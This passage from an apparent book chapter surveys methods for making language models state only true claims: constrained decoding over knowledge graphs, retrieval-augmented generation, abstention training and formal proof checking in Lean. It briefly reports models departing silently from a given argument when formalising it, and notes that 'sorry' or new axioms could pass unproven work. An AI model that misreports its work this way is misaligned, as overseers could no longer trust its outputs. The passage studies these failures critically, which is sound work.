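In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built their prefix tree from paths, chains of connected triples, so that the system could answer questions that need more than one fact. Their program starts from the names in the question and collects every path of up to two triples. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, writes ten paths under the constraint, then proposes an answer for each path without it. A larger model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads the paths and proposals and writes the final answer, also without a constraint.

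Luo and colleagues tested the system on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about the knowledge graph Freebase. With GPT-4o-mini, it found a correct answer to 92% of the questions in WebQSP and 76% in CWQ. They also claim "zero hallucination", but only for the paths. They checked the paths behind correct answers and found all of them in the graph, which the constraint guarantees.

Removing the constraint lowered accuracy on WebQSP but barely changed it on CWQ, where the share of correct answers with a valid path fell to 48%. So on CWQ the constraint mainly made the reasoning easier to verify. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

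A path can also be valid but irrelevant. The tree kept every path inside the graph, but the models needed training to pick useful ones. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B wrote paths that led to a correct answer 28% of the time, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 39% of the time. ChatGPT scored 59% without a graph. A fine-tuned model with only half a billion weights reached 87%.

Even a useful path may not prove the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system wrote that he has a child, Thomas, and that Thomas has a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Both triples are true and the answer is right, but two people can have a child without being married. Ferguson also has children from an earlier marriage, so a path of the same form could have led to his former wife.

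Newer systems vary what goes into the tree. *ReFactX* (2025) draws on much larger stores and inserts constrained facts into the model's written reasoning. *NaviGATE* (2026) permits only the names of things in its graph, so any name it produces exists there but may be the wrong answer. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes several others, including one that updates its tree while the model writes. The survey treats a path's fit to the question as a separate requirement that a valid path may not meet.

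Long paths are another problem. If each item in a graph has 50 links, then from any one item there are 50 paths of one triple, 2,500 of two and 125,000 of three. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) tested the system of Luo and colleagues with paths of at most two triples because longer ones were impractical, although many of the paper's questions needed them.

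Missing facts are harder to deal with. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that an incomplete graph is not enough, in general, to distinguish a false claim from a true one that nobody recorded. Better search doesn't help, because the graph doesn't contain the missing information.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

*AdapTrack* (2025) formally defines the ideal constraint as one that removes the forbidden outputs and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Masking one token at a time doesn't do this, because the program checks only whether a token can lead to a permitted output, not how likely it is to.

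Suppose someone asks which capital is furthest upstream on the Danube. The answer is Vienna. The model gives 40% to Vienna, 5% to Budapest and 55% to Bucharest, which isn't on the Danube. If "Budapest" and "Bucharest" both begin with the token "Bu", that token has a probability of 60%. The program permits it because Budapest is on the tree. The only permitted continuation is then "dapest", so Budapest ends up with 60%, even though the model gave Vienna eight times the probability of Budapest. Without the distortion, Vienna would get 89% and Budapest 11%.

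*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a clearer example. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule is that a string starting with 0 must be 00000. That leaves 17 permitted strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

An exact correction requires the total probability of all valid continuations of each token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) approximates the correction by sampling repeatedly, which takes more computation. In the Danube example, keeping both cities as candidates and comparing their original probabilities would be enough. Keeping ten paths, as Luo and colleagues do, should have a similar effect.

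### Putting facts into attention

Gupta and Choudhary (2025), in *Fact Grounded Attention*, intervene before the model scores any output tokens. Before the transformer turns the match between a query and a key, *S*, into an attention weight, their system changes it to

*S* + *α* × *G*

To compute *G*, a program recognises a product in the text, such as the iPhone 15 Pro, and fetches a vector that encodes its specifications. It compares this vector with each token's query and adds the result, multiplied by a gate *α*, to the scores of the tokens that name the product. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that should be high for factual questions and low for creative writing. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so with *α* = 0.8 and *G* = 5, adding *αG* = 4 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by *e*⁴, or about 55.

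When *α* is at least 0.8, the system also blocks every output token that doesn't fit the fetched facts. The guarantee of a correct answer comes from this step, called constrained decoding. The guarantee holds only if the program identified the right product, the store has the fact, and the permitted tokens cover every valid way of writing it.

They modified Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, and gave it a store of about 1,600 specifications of phones, laptops and electric cars. On 1,107 questions about such products, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 87.1% without training, and to 99.7% after they trained the gate and a small related component. With half the store missing, accuracy fell to 52.1%. If the system still answered nearly all the questions covered by the remaining half correctly, it got only about 5% of the other questions right, no better than the original model.

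The explanation for these results is weak. The published equations change how much each token draws on other tokens in the text, but they don't add the fact itself. More attention to the words "iPhone 15 Pro" can't supply a battery capacity that the model never learned. Yet Gupta and Choudhary report 79.2% accuracy with the mask removed, compared with 61.8% for the mask alone. They also report large gains on general trivia, although the only store they describe covers products.

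One of their examples also shows the effect of an error in the store. They count the original model's output that the Tesla Model Y Long Range has five seats as an error because their store lists seven. Tesla sold the car with five seats as standard and seven as an option.

Gupta and Choudhary left the model's original weights unchanged, so turning their system off restores the original model. They report no test of the model's general ability with the system on.

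### Training a model to look facts up

The third approach keeps specific facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and insert a lookup before each one. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the lookup comes after "on" and contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, followed by the value the store returns.

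In pretraining, the returned value doesn't count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write the query and use the result, but training does little to make it memorise the date. When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match among 54.6 million triples and inserts the value, and the model then continues writing.

The largest model, with only 382 million weights, scored 31.9% on FActScore, which measures roughly the share of claims in a generated biography that Wikipedia supports. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 14.0%. With the store disconnected, the largest model scored 12.8%, so the gain came from the lookups.

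General ability did not measurably decline. The model averaged 37.8% on five tests of language understanding, and the ordinary model averaged 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small have very little general ability to lose.

Most of the claims in the biographies were still unsupported. In one about the footballer Ko Itakura, a model's query returned the name of a club instead of the date he joined it, and the model wrote "July 30, 2015" anyway. Zhao and colleagues also used a prefix tree to restrict queries to entries in the store. This lowered the score from 31.9% to 23.5%, perhaps because the relatively small store left too few options.

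*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with the model's internal vector. When the model signals that it needs a fact, the program searches up to 2.2 billion short pieces of text for the closest match to the vector at that point. With 360 million weights and 90 billion tokens of training text, Co-LMLM scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, while an ordinary model with the same training scored 1.3. Co-LMLM's score is about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model. Most of Co-LMLM's errors on another test, PopQA, came from retrieving the wrong fact.

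Pretraining is expensive, so *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Each of the 99 relations in its knowledge graph has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, the 8-billion-weight model improved from 27% to 81%.

| System | Weights | FActScore without lookups | FActScore with lookups | Effect on general ability |
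|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 382 million | 14.0% | 31.9% | None measurable on five basic tests |
| Feldman and colleagues | 360 million | 11.9% | 33.3% | Similar scores on basic tests |
| Crespin and colleagues | 8 billion | 26.4% | 57.3% | Worse at predicting ordinary text |

The last entry refers to perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On text without lookups, the fine-tuned models had 19% to 27% higher perplexity than models fine-tuned on the same passages in plain form. Crespin and colleagues describe this as trading performance on ordinary text for skill with queries.

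They also compared KARLA with a simpler method that puts the relevant part of the graph in the prompt. They write that KARLA did better on both tests, but in their table it is ahead on biographies for only one of the four model sizes.

KARLA's clearest advantage appeared when the store contradicted the model's memory. Crespin and colleagues swapped the facts about 400 subjects, so that Paris, for example, might get the population of London. KARLA gave the new answer 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompt method. For the most popular subjects, the prompt method's rate was only 78%, because the model often ignored the prompt and answered from memory. KARLA's reliance on the store is useful for updating facts, but it also means that KARLA will repeat any errors in the store.

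None of these systems reliably abstains when a lookup fails. Zhao and colleagues' model receives the word "unknown", but they didn't train it to respond to this. Crespin and colleagues made 10% of lookups fail in training so that their model would learn to answer from its own memory instead. That is the opposite of a truth constraint, although the system could at least mark such answers as unsupported. They could probably have used the same examples to teach the model to abstain.

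### What acting early gains

Unlike a gate, a constraint during generation can turn a wrong answer into a right one. It also avoids some of the problems of claim extraction, because when a program inserts a value, the system can already trace it to the entry it came from.

But this covers only part of the text. In Crespin and colleagues' test passages, 22% of the tokens came directly from the general knowledge graph. The model writes the rest freely, so even if a lookup returns the correct date of Napoleon's birth, the model can still write that he died on that date. A gate that checks the finished sentence might catch this mistake.

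A gate can also take the end of a sentence into account. Suppose a model has written "The idea that Aristotle was influenced by" and is about to write "Galileo is a myth". A mask that blocks every false triple would block "Galileo" and so prevent a true and useful sentence. The two methods can be combined, so that lookups supply the facts and a checker tests how the model uses them.

None of these studies shows that constraints during writing work on open-ended text at the scale of leading models. The largest models trained for the task had 8 billion weights, and in Luo and colleagues' system, the more capable model wrote its answers without constraints. The open-ended tests were short biographies, where the best score was only 59%, from a KARLA model with 4 billion weights.

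Lack of access used to be another obstacle. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that services such as OpenAI's did not give outsiders the token probabilities that masking needs. But a company can always use masking on its own model, so lack of access doesn't explain the lack of evidence at scale.

The benefit may also shrink as models grow. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), well-matched constraints helped a model with 2 billion weights more than one with 32 billion. That result is for programming rather than factual recall, but larger models also recall more facts, so a store would help them less. The gains would probably last longest on obscure facts, where the store is also most likely to have gaps.

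## Does answering from retrieved documents count as grounding?

The most widely used form of evidential grounding, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is much simpler than the systems in the previous section. A search program adds documents to the prompt, and an ordinary model writes the answer. RAG greatly improved a small Gemini model's accuracy on the rivers questions described earlier.

If a lawyer asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the program finds the record of the case, and the model only has to copy the year. But the model can still give a different year, because the documents change how probable each token is without ruling any out.

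A model given retrieved documents can ignore them and answer from memory, as one sometimes did in Crespin and colleagues' experiment with swapped facts. It can also misread a document or add claims the document doesn't support. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) uses the term "contextual hallucination" for output that contradicts or ignores the prompt.

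Asking a model for citations doesn't ensure that its answer comes from the retrieved documents. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, an article for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu argues that a model picks its quotation after it has answered, so the quotation can be genuine even if the answer came from somewhere else. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. A quotation still gives the reader something to check, which an answer from memory does not.

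### Legal research tools

Lawyers were early customers for RAG, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products: Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

The study used 202 questions, which were registered in advance so that they could not be chosen based on the results. Eighty were general legal research, 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

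Magesh and colleagues read every response and counted it as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. GPT-4, which answered without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three, so retrieval probably reduced hallucinations.

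Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate overstates its reliability, because more than 60% of its responses were incomplete. If at least 17% of all responses were hallucinations and fewer than 40% were complete, then more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations. That share is about the same as for Westlaw's tool and roughly twice the share for Lexis+ AI.

Some errors began with the search. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by another judge. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a real case.

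Other errors came from the model. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

In a trial question that did not count towards the results, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that had not been overturned but relied on an older one that the Supreme Court had overruled. This error is harder to spot than an invented case, because a lawyer who clicks the link will find a genuine opinion that seems to support the answer.

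The tested products date from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, so the percentages are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use today. But a better model alone would not prevent the last error, because the tool also has to look up what later courts did.

### Does the prompt contain enough to answer?

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the error may come from the search or the model. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the two by asking whether the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite answer. They call such text sufficient.

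*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is very relevant but insufficient. The CERN passage would be sufficient even if the story were false, because the definition requires only a plausible answer.

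To judge sufficiency at scale, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question and the text, but not the correct answer. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They also tested several models on these examples, using the human labels to divide them:

| Model | Sufficient text: correct / wrong / abstained | Insufficient text: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
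| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 3.2% / 11.1% | 9.6% / 36.5% / 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 12.7% / 4.8% | 23.1% / 15.4% / 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 14.3% / 1.6% | 9.6% / 40.4% / 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 25.4% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 34.6% / 55.8% |

Better search would therefore remove many errors but not all. Even when the retrieved text contained the answer, Gemini answered one question in seven incorrectly. When the text was insufficient, all four models abstained at least half the time, but every model except GPT-4o was wrong on most of the questions it did answer.

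Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less when they receive documents. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 18.6%. These drops are not necessarily bad. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. About 77% of those questions came with enough text to answer them, so a perfect system would have stopped abstaining on most of them.

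More worryingly, Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The first percentage covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search failed, which may be harder. That difference probably doesn't explain the entire increase, so insufficient documents seem to have made Gemma more likely to answer.

On standard benchmarks, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient, often from memory and sometimes by guessing between yes and no. Abstaining on all such questions would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. The method still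 lets unsupported answers through if the model is confident enough, so it filters out answers that are likely to be wrong more than answers that lack evidence.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, the text was insufficient to answer the question, and the answer was replaced with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The 400 examples apparently did less to make the model abstain than the other 1,600 did to make it answer.

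Newer models can behave very differently. In *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, adding five retrieved abstracts to the prompt lowered the scores of three open models by 0.18 to 0.31 compared with no documents. The two Qwen models abstained more when the right abstract was missing, even on questions they could have answered from memory. The third, gpt-oss-20b, usually stopped without a final answer.

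How bad the Qwen models' lower score is depends partly on what users want. Abstaining was correct if they want only answers that the documents support, but the documents did harm if they want as many right answers as possible. *MuninAI* recommends searching repeatedly and checking the results rather than searching once. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system that also keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

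### When the documents disagree

More searching can also turn up documents that contradict each other. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient unless it contains a way to resolve the contradiction. If two pages give different opening years for a bridge, the system should abstain unless one page corrects the other.

In Hintsanen's 2026 test, described earlier, models usually picked one of the two sources and stuck to it, and the gate let most of these answers through. A citation check that looked only at the source the model chose would have the same weakness.

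### Training with Merlin and Morgana

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Parcalabescu's article, trains a model to detect when the evidence is missing. It adapts a method for classifiers from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). Merlin and Arthur are names from complexity theory, where Merlin is a prover who tries to convince Arthur, a verifier, that a claim is true.

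Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who found a defect 15 working days ago and has now notified the supplier by signed letter. The contract requires notice within 10 working days, so the notice is too late. Suppose the search misses that clause and finds only one requiring notice in writing. A model that treats this as the only requirement will answer that the notice is in time, because the letter meets it. The model should instead answer that the retrieved text doesn't settle the question.

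The training produces pairs of this kind automatically. Arthur is the language model, and Merlin and Morgana are procedures that hide parts of the text. Merlin hides distracting sentences and keeps the deadline, while Morgana hides the deadline and keeps the rest. Arthur isn't told which procedure prepared the text. It does badly on Morgana's versions if it always answers, and on Merlin's if it always abstains.

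A program chooses the sentences by blocking attention to each one in turn and recording how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin hides the sentences whose absence leaves the correct answer most probable, and Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most probable. Each hides 60% of the text. The program repeats this as Arthur learns, and nobody has to label any question as unanswerable.

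In the 2025 paper, Arthur is allowed to either abstain or give the correct answer when shown Morgana's text, because some evidence may survive in it. This rule also rewards a correct answer from memory, which a grounded model should not give. Parcalabescu reports newer tests with a stricter rule that accepts only abstention.

Deiseroth and colleagues trained three small models on three sets of questions. *Completeness* is the share of Merlin's texts on which the model answers correctly, and *soundness* is the share of Morgana's texts on which it avoids a wrong answer. They measured both only on questions that the model gets right with the full text. The table shows Qwen3-4B after ordinary fine-tuning, then after Merlin-Arthur training:

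| Questions | Accuracy with full text | Completeness | Soundness | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81% → 80% | 99% → 95% | 84% → 98% | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | 84% → 86% | 99% → 93% | 24% → 92% | 0 → 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 62% → 62% | 98% → 100% | 92% → 85% | 0.17 → 0.55 |

The HotpotQA result is the most impressive. That set has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to abstain. Before any fine-tuning, the model's soundness was 39%, even though it was prompted to reject questions that the text didn't answer. The other two models improved about as much. The likely reason is that Arthur is given the same question with and without the evidence, whereas Joren and colleagues changed the answers to some questions and kept the rest as they were.

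### What the grounding score guarantees

Let *c* be the share of Merlin's texts on which Arthur fails to answer correctly, and *s* the share of Morgana's on which it gives a wrong answer. Deiseroth and colleagues combine them into one error rate,

*e* = *c* + *s*/(1 − *c* + *s*)

and define the grounding score as

1 − *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, then *e* = 0.1 + 0.1/1 = 0.2, *H* is 0.72 and the score is 0.28. If both are 95%, the score is 0.53.

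The theorem behind the score treats the task as a choice between two classes, the correct answer and everything else. Under the theorem, a score of 0.28 means that the text Merlin leaves visible carries at least 0.28 bits of information about the class, out of a maximum of one. It doesn't mean that 28% of the answers came from the documents. The score is also an average over a test set, so it can't show whether a particular answer came from them. Parcalabescu describes the score as applying to a single answer, which the theorem doesn't support.

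The guarantee depends on three assumptions, including that the two classes are equally common and that Morgana is at least as good at finding misleading text as Merlin is at finding helpful text. If Morgana were only half as good, the guaranteed score at 90% completeness and soundness would be 0.14 instead of 0.28. The formula implies that a weak Morgana makes the score too optimistic, because Arthur looks sounder when Morgana misses texts that would fool it. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana only makes the score too pessimistic, but also reports that the chosen sentences closely matched those from an exhaustive search.

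The third assumption is roughly that no piece of text is much more typical of one class than of the other. Deiseroth and colleagues say this could fail in data with many conflicting statements, and suggest filtering out such data. So the guarantee is weakest where documents disagree, and training with Morgana doesn't prepare the model for that case, because Morgana hides evidence but never adds false evidence.

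The published TriviaQA scores also don't match the formula and the percentages in the table, which give a fall from about 0.55 before Merlin-Arthur training to 0.44 after. The published scores rise from 0.17 to 0.55. For the other two datasets, the formula gives roughly the published scores, so the improvement on HotpotQA is much better supported than the one on TriviaQA.

Parcalabescu also describes a test on German law, using 100 questions about the planning documents for a hydrogen pipeline. The documents did not settle 22 of the questions, and all the systems had the same instruction to abstain when in doubt. An internal Aleph Alpha model with 30 billion weights identified 20 of these 22 as unanswerable after Merlin-Arthur training, compared with 11 after standard training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 identified 16, and its newer Opus 5 identified only 6.

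The Aleph Alpha model gave 5 wrong verdicts in total and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy. The Aleph Alpha model must therefore have abstained on at least ten questions that the documents did answer. Aleph Alpha ran the test itself and asked each question once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 20 and 11 is large for two versions of the same model.

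### Whether the document is true

Plain RAG is not a truth constraint, because no step tests whether the documents support the answer. Adding a sufficiency check can make it one, and Merlin-Arthur training teaches the model a similar constraint as a tendency. Both concern whether the documents support the answer, and the documents may be wrong. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained their way will treat misinformation in its documents as proof. Even a model with perfect evidential closure, which says only what its evidence entails, would repeat the mistakes in that evidence.

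Moving the question of truth from the model to the document is still useful. A document usually has an author and a date, and people can compare it with other documents or correct it much more easily than they can a fact stored in a model's weights.

How much retrieval helps depends on the kind of fact. A ten-day deadline in a contract exists because the contract sets it, so a model that reads the current contract correctly will get the deadline right. A web page that gives a river's length only reports it, and may be wrong. A court opinion can create a rule that a later court abolishes, so a legal tool must check whether the opinion is still good law as well as quote it accurately.

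## What happens where claims can be checked by formal proof?

A model can read a retrieved document correctly and still repeat the document's mistakes. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence than a document, because anyone who accepts the starting assumptions and checks every step can be sure of the conclusion. People often miss errors in long proofs, so some mathematicians now write their proofs in a language that a program can check.

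### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most of the AI systems described below use one called Lean. A part of Lean called the kernel checks whether a proof is correct (*Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points*, 2026). The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect closely. Users write proofs with tactics, which are commands for particular kinds of step, and can use Mathlib, a library of mathematics already written in Lean.

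Here is a short theorem: *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In Lean, the statement and a proof look like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have f : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [f]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines state the theorem, and the rest is the proof. The line starting with "have" rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the tactic "ring" confirms this by algebra. The last line uses the fact that a square is never negative. Since *x* + 1 isn't negative either, the product can't be negative.

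Suppose a model first proposes the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. Lean rejects the line and returns an error message, which the system adds to the model's prompt. The model then tries (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepts the proof. If the model runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

Releasing only accepted proofs is the strictest truth constraint that works in practice. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and only gives a warning, so a system using Lean must reject any file that contains it. It must also reject files that add new axioms, since a user could add the theorem itself as an axiom.

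Guessing does no harm under such a strict check, because a system can try thousands of wrong proofs and release only the one that works. The failed attempts waste only computing time. Lean is also a good source of rewards for reinforcement learning, because a convincing but false proof gets no reward, whereas it might fool a human rater.

### AlphaProof and Harmonic's Aristotle

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find Lean proofs in this way. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. According to Nature Asia (2025), the score was equivalent to a silver medal.

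The company Harmonic reached gold-medal level a year later with a system named Aristotle. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes how a language model writes an ordinary proof, then breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translates each lemma into Lean. A search program tries to prove the lemmas step by step. The system keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts, the model revises the list, and the process repeats.

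Harmonic's system solved five of the six problems in 2025. In one of its informal proofs, the model confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. The system repaired this mistake when it translated the argument into Lean.

The search program also tries to prove the negation of each goal, so it can sometimes show that a claim is false instead of abstaining. In a few chapters of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample for each.

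When Harmonic's Aristotle can't complete a proof, it can identify what is missing. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested Aristotle on formalising a research paper. After 40 hours, Aristotle returned 751 lines of Lean with two gaps marked "sorry", and a report describing both as too deep for it to automate. The rival system then filled both. Such an abstention therefore means only that Aristotle didn't find a proof, not that the claim is false.

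### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

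A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs not verified in Lean contain errors, possibly serious ones.

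Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Publishing only those would have been a real truth constraint, but would also have meant withholding 58% of the main results, most of which may well be correct.

Outsiders have checked only a small part of the release. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the 372 families and labels the main result as formalised in 19 of them, but its author did not rerun the Lean files. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

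*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a tool that uses leading language models to review papers, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. This account seems to come from the tool's developers, so it needs independent confirmation.

It also includes a warning about relying on language models as reviewers. GPT-6 Pro had repaired an earlier error in a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

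### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone might claim that *n* − 5 is never negative for any whole number *n*. This is false, since 3 − 5 = −2. But a translator could write it in Lean as

```
theorem wrong (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n - 5 := Nat.zero_le _
```

and Lean will accept the proof. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean defines subtraction on them so that 3 − 5 is 0. The formal statement is true, but it isn't the claim that the author made. If the translator had declared *n* to be an integer, no proof would have been possible. A translator can also include assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable.

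Experts make such mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement in depth, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it.

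Browning and colleagues fixed all of these, and nobody has found another mistake since they released the set. They also cite FormalConjectures, a collection of mainly open problems, which has needed 511 corrections for 3,604 statements, or about 14 per 100. Some statements may have needed more than one correction.

Automatic translation was less reliable in AlphaProof. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, it succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. DeepMind used the translator to turn about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation does little harm there, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still useful for training, but it would mislead a user checking a particular claim. In the 2025 Olympiad test, the Harmonic Team translated the problems by hand.

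Even so, Lean greatly reduces how much people have to check. To trust a result with a 100-page proof, a mathematician needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

### A valid proof that differs from the written one

The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this by giving GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of the short theorem above that used the wrong factorisation, and asking it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. The theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong. The model had to produce a proof that Lean accepts, and it could do so only by departing from that argument.

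They found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The main theorem can therefore be reliable even if the paper's lemmas are not. A mathematician who uses the lemma from the paper is relying on a claim that Lean hasn't checked.

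They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every text faithfully. Like the diagonal arguments discussed earlier, this result covers the worst case and doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

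### What mathematicians can't yet state

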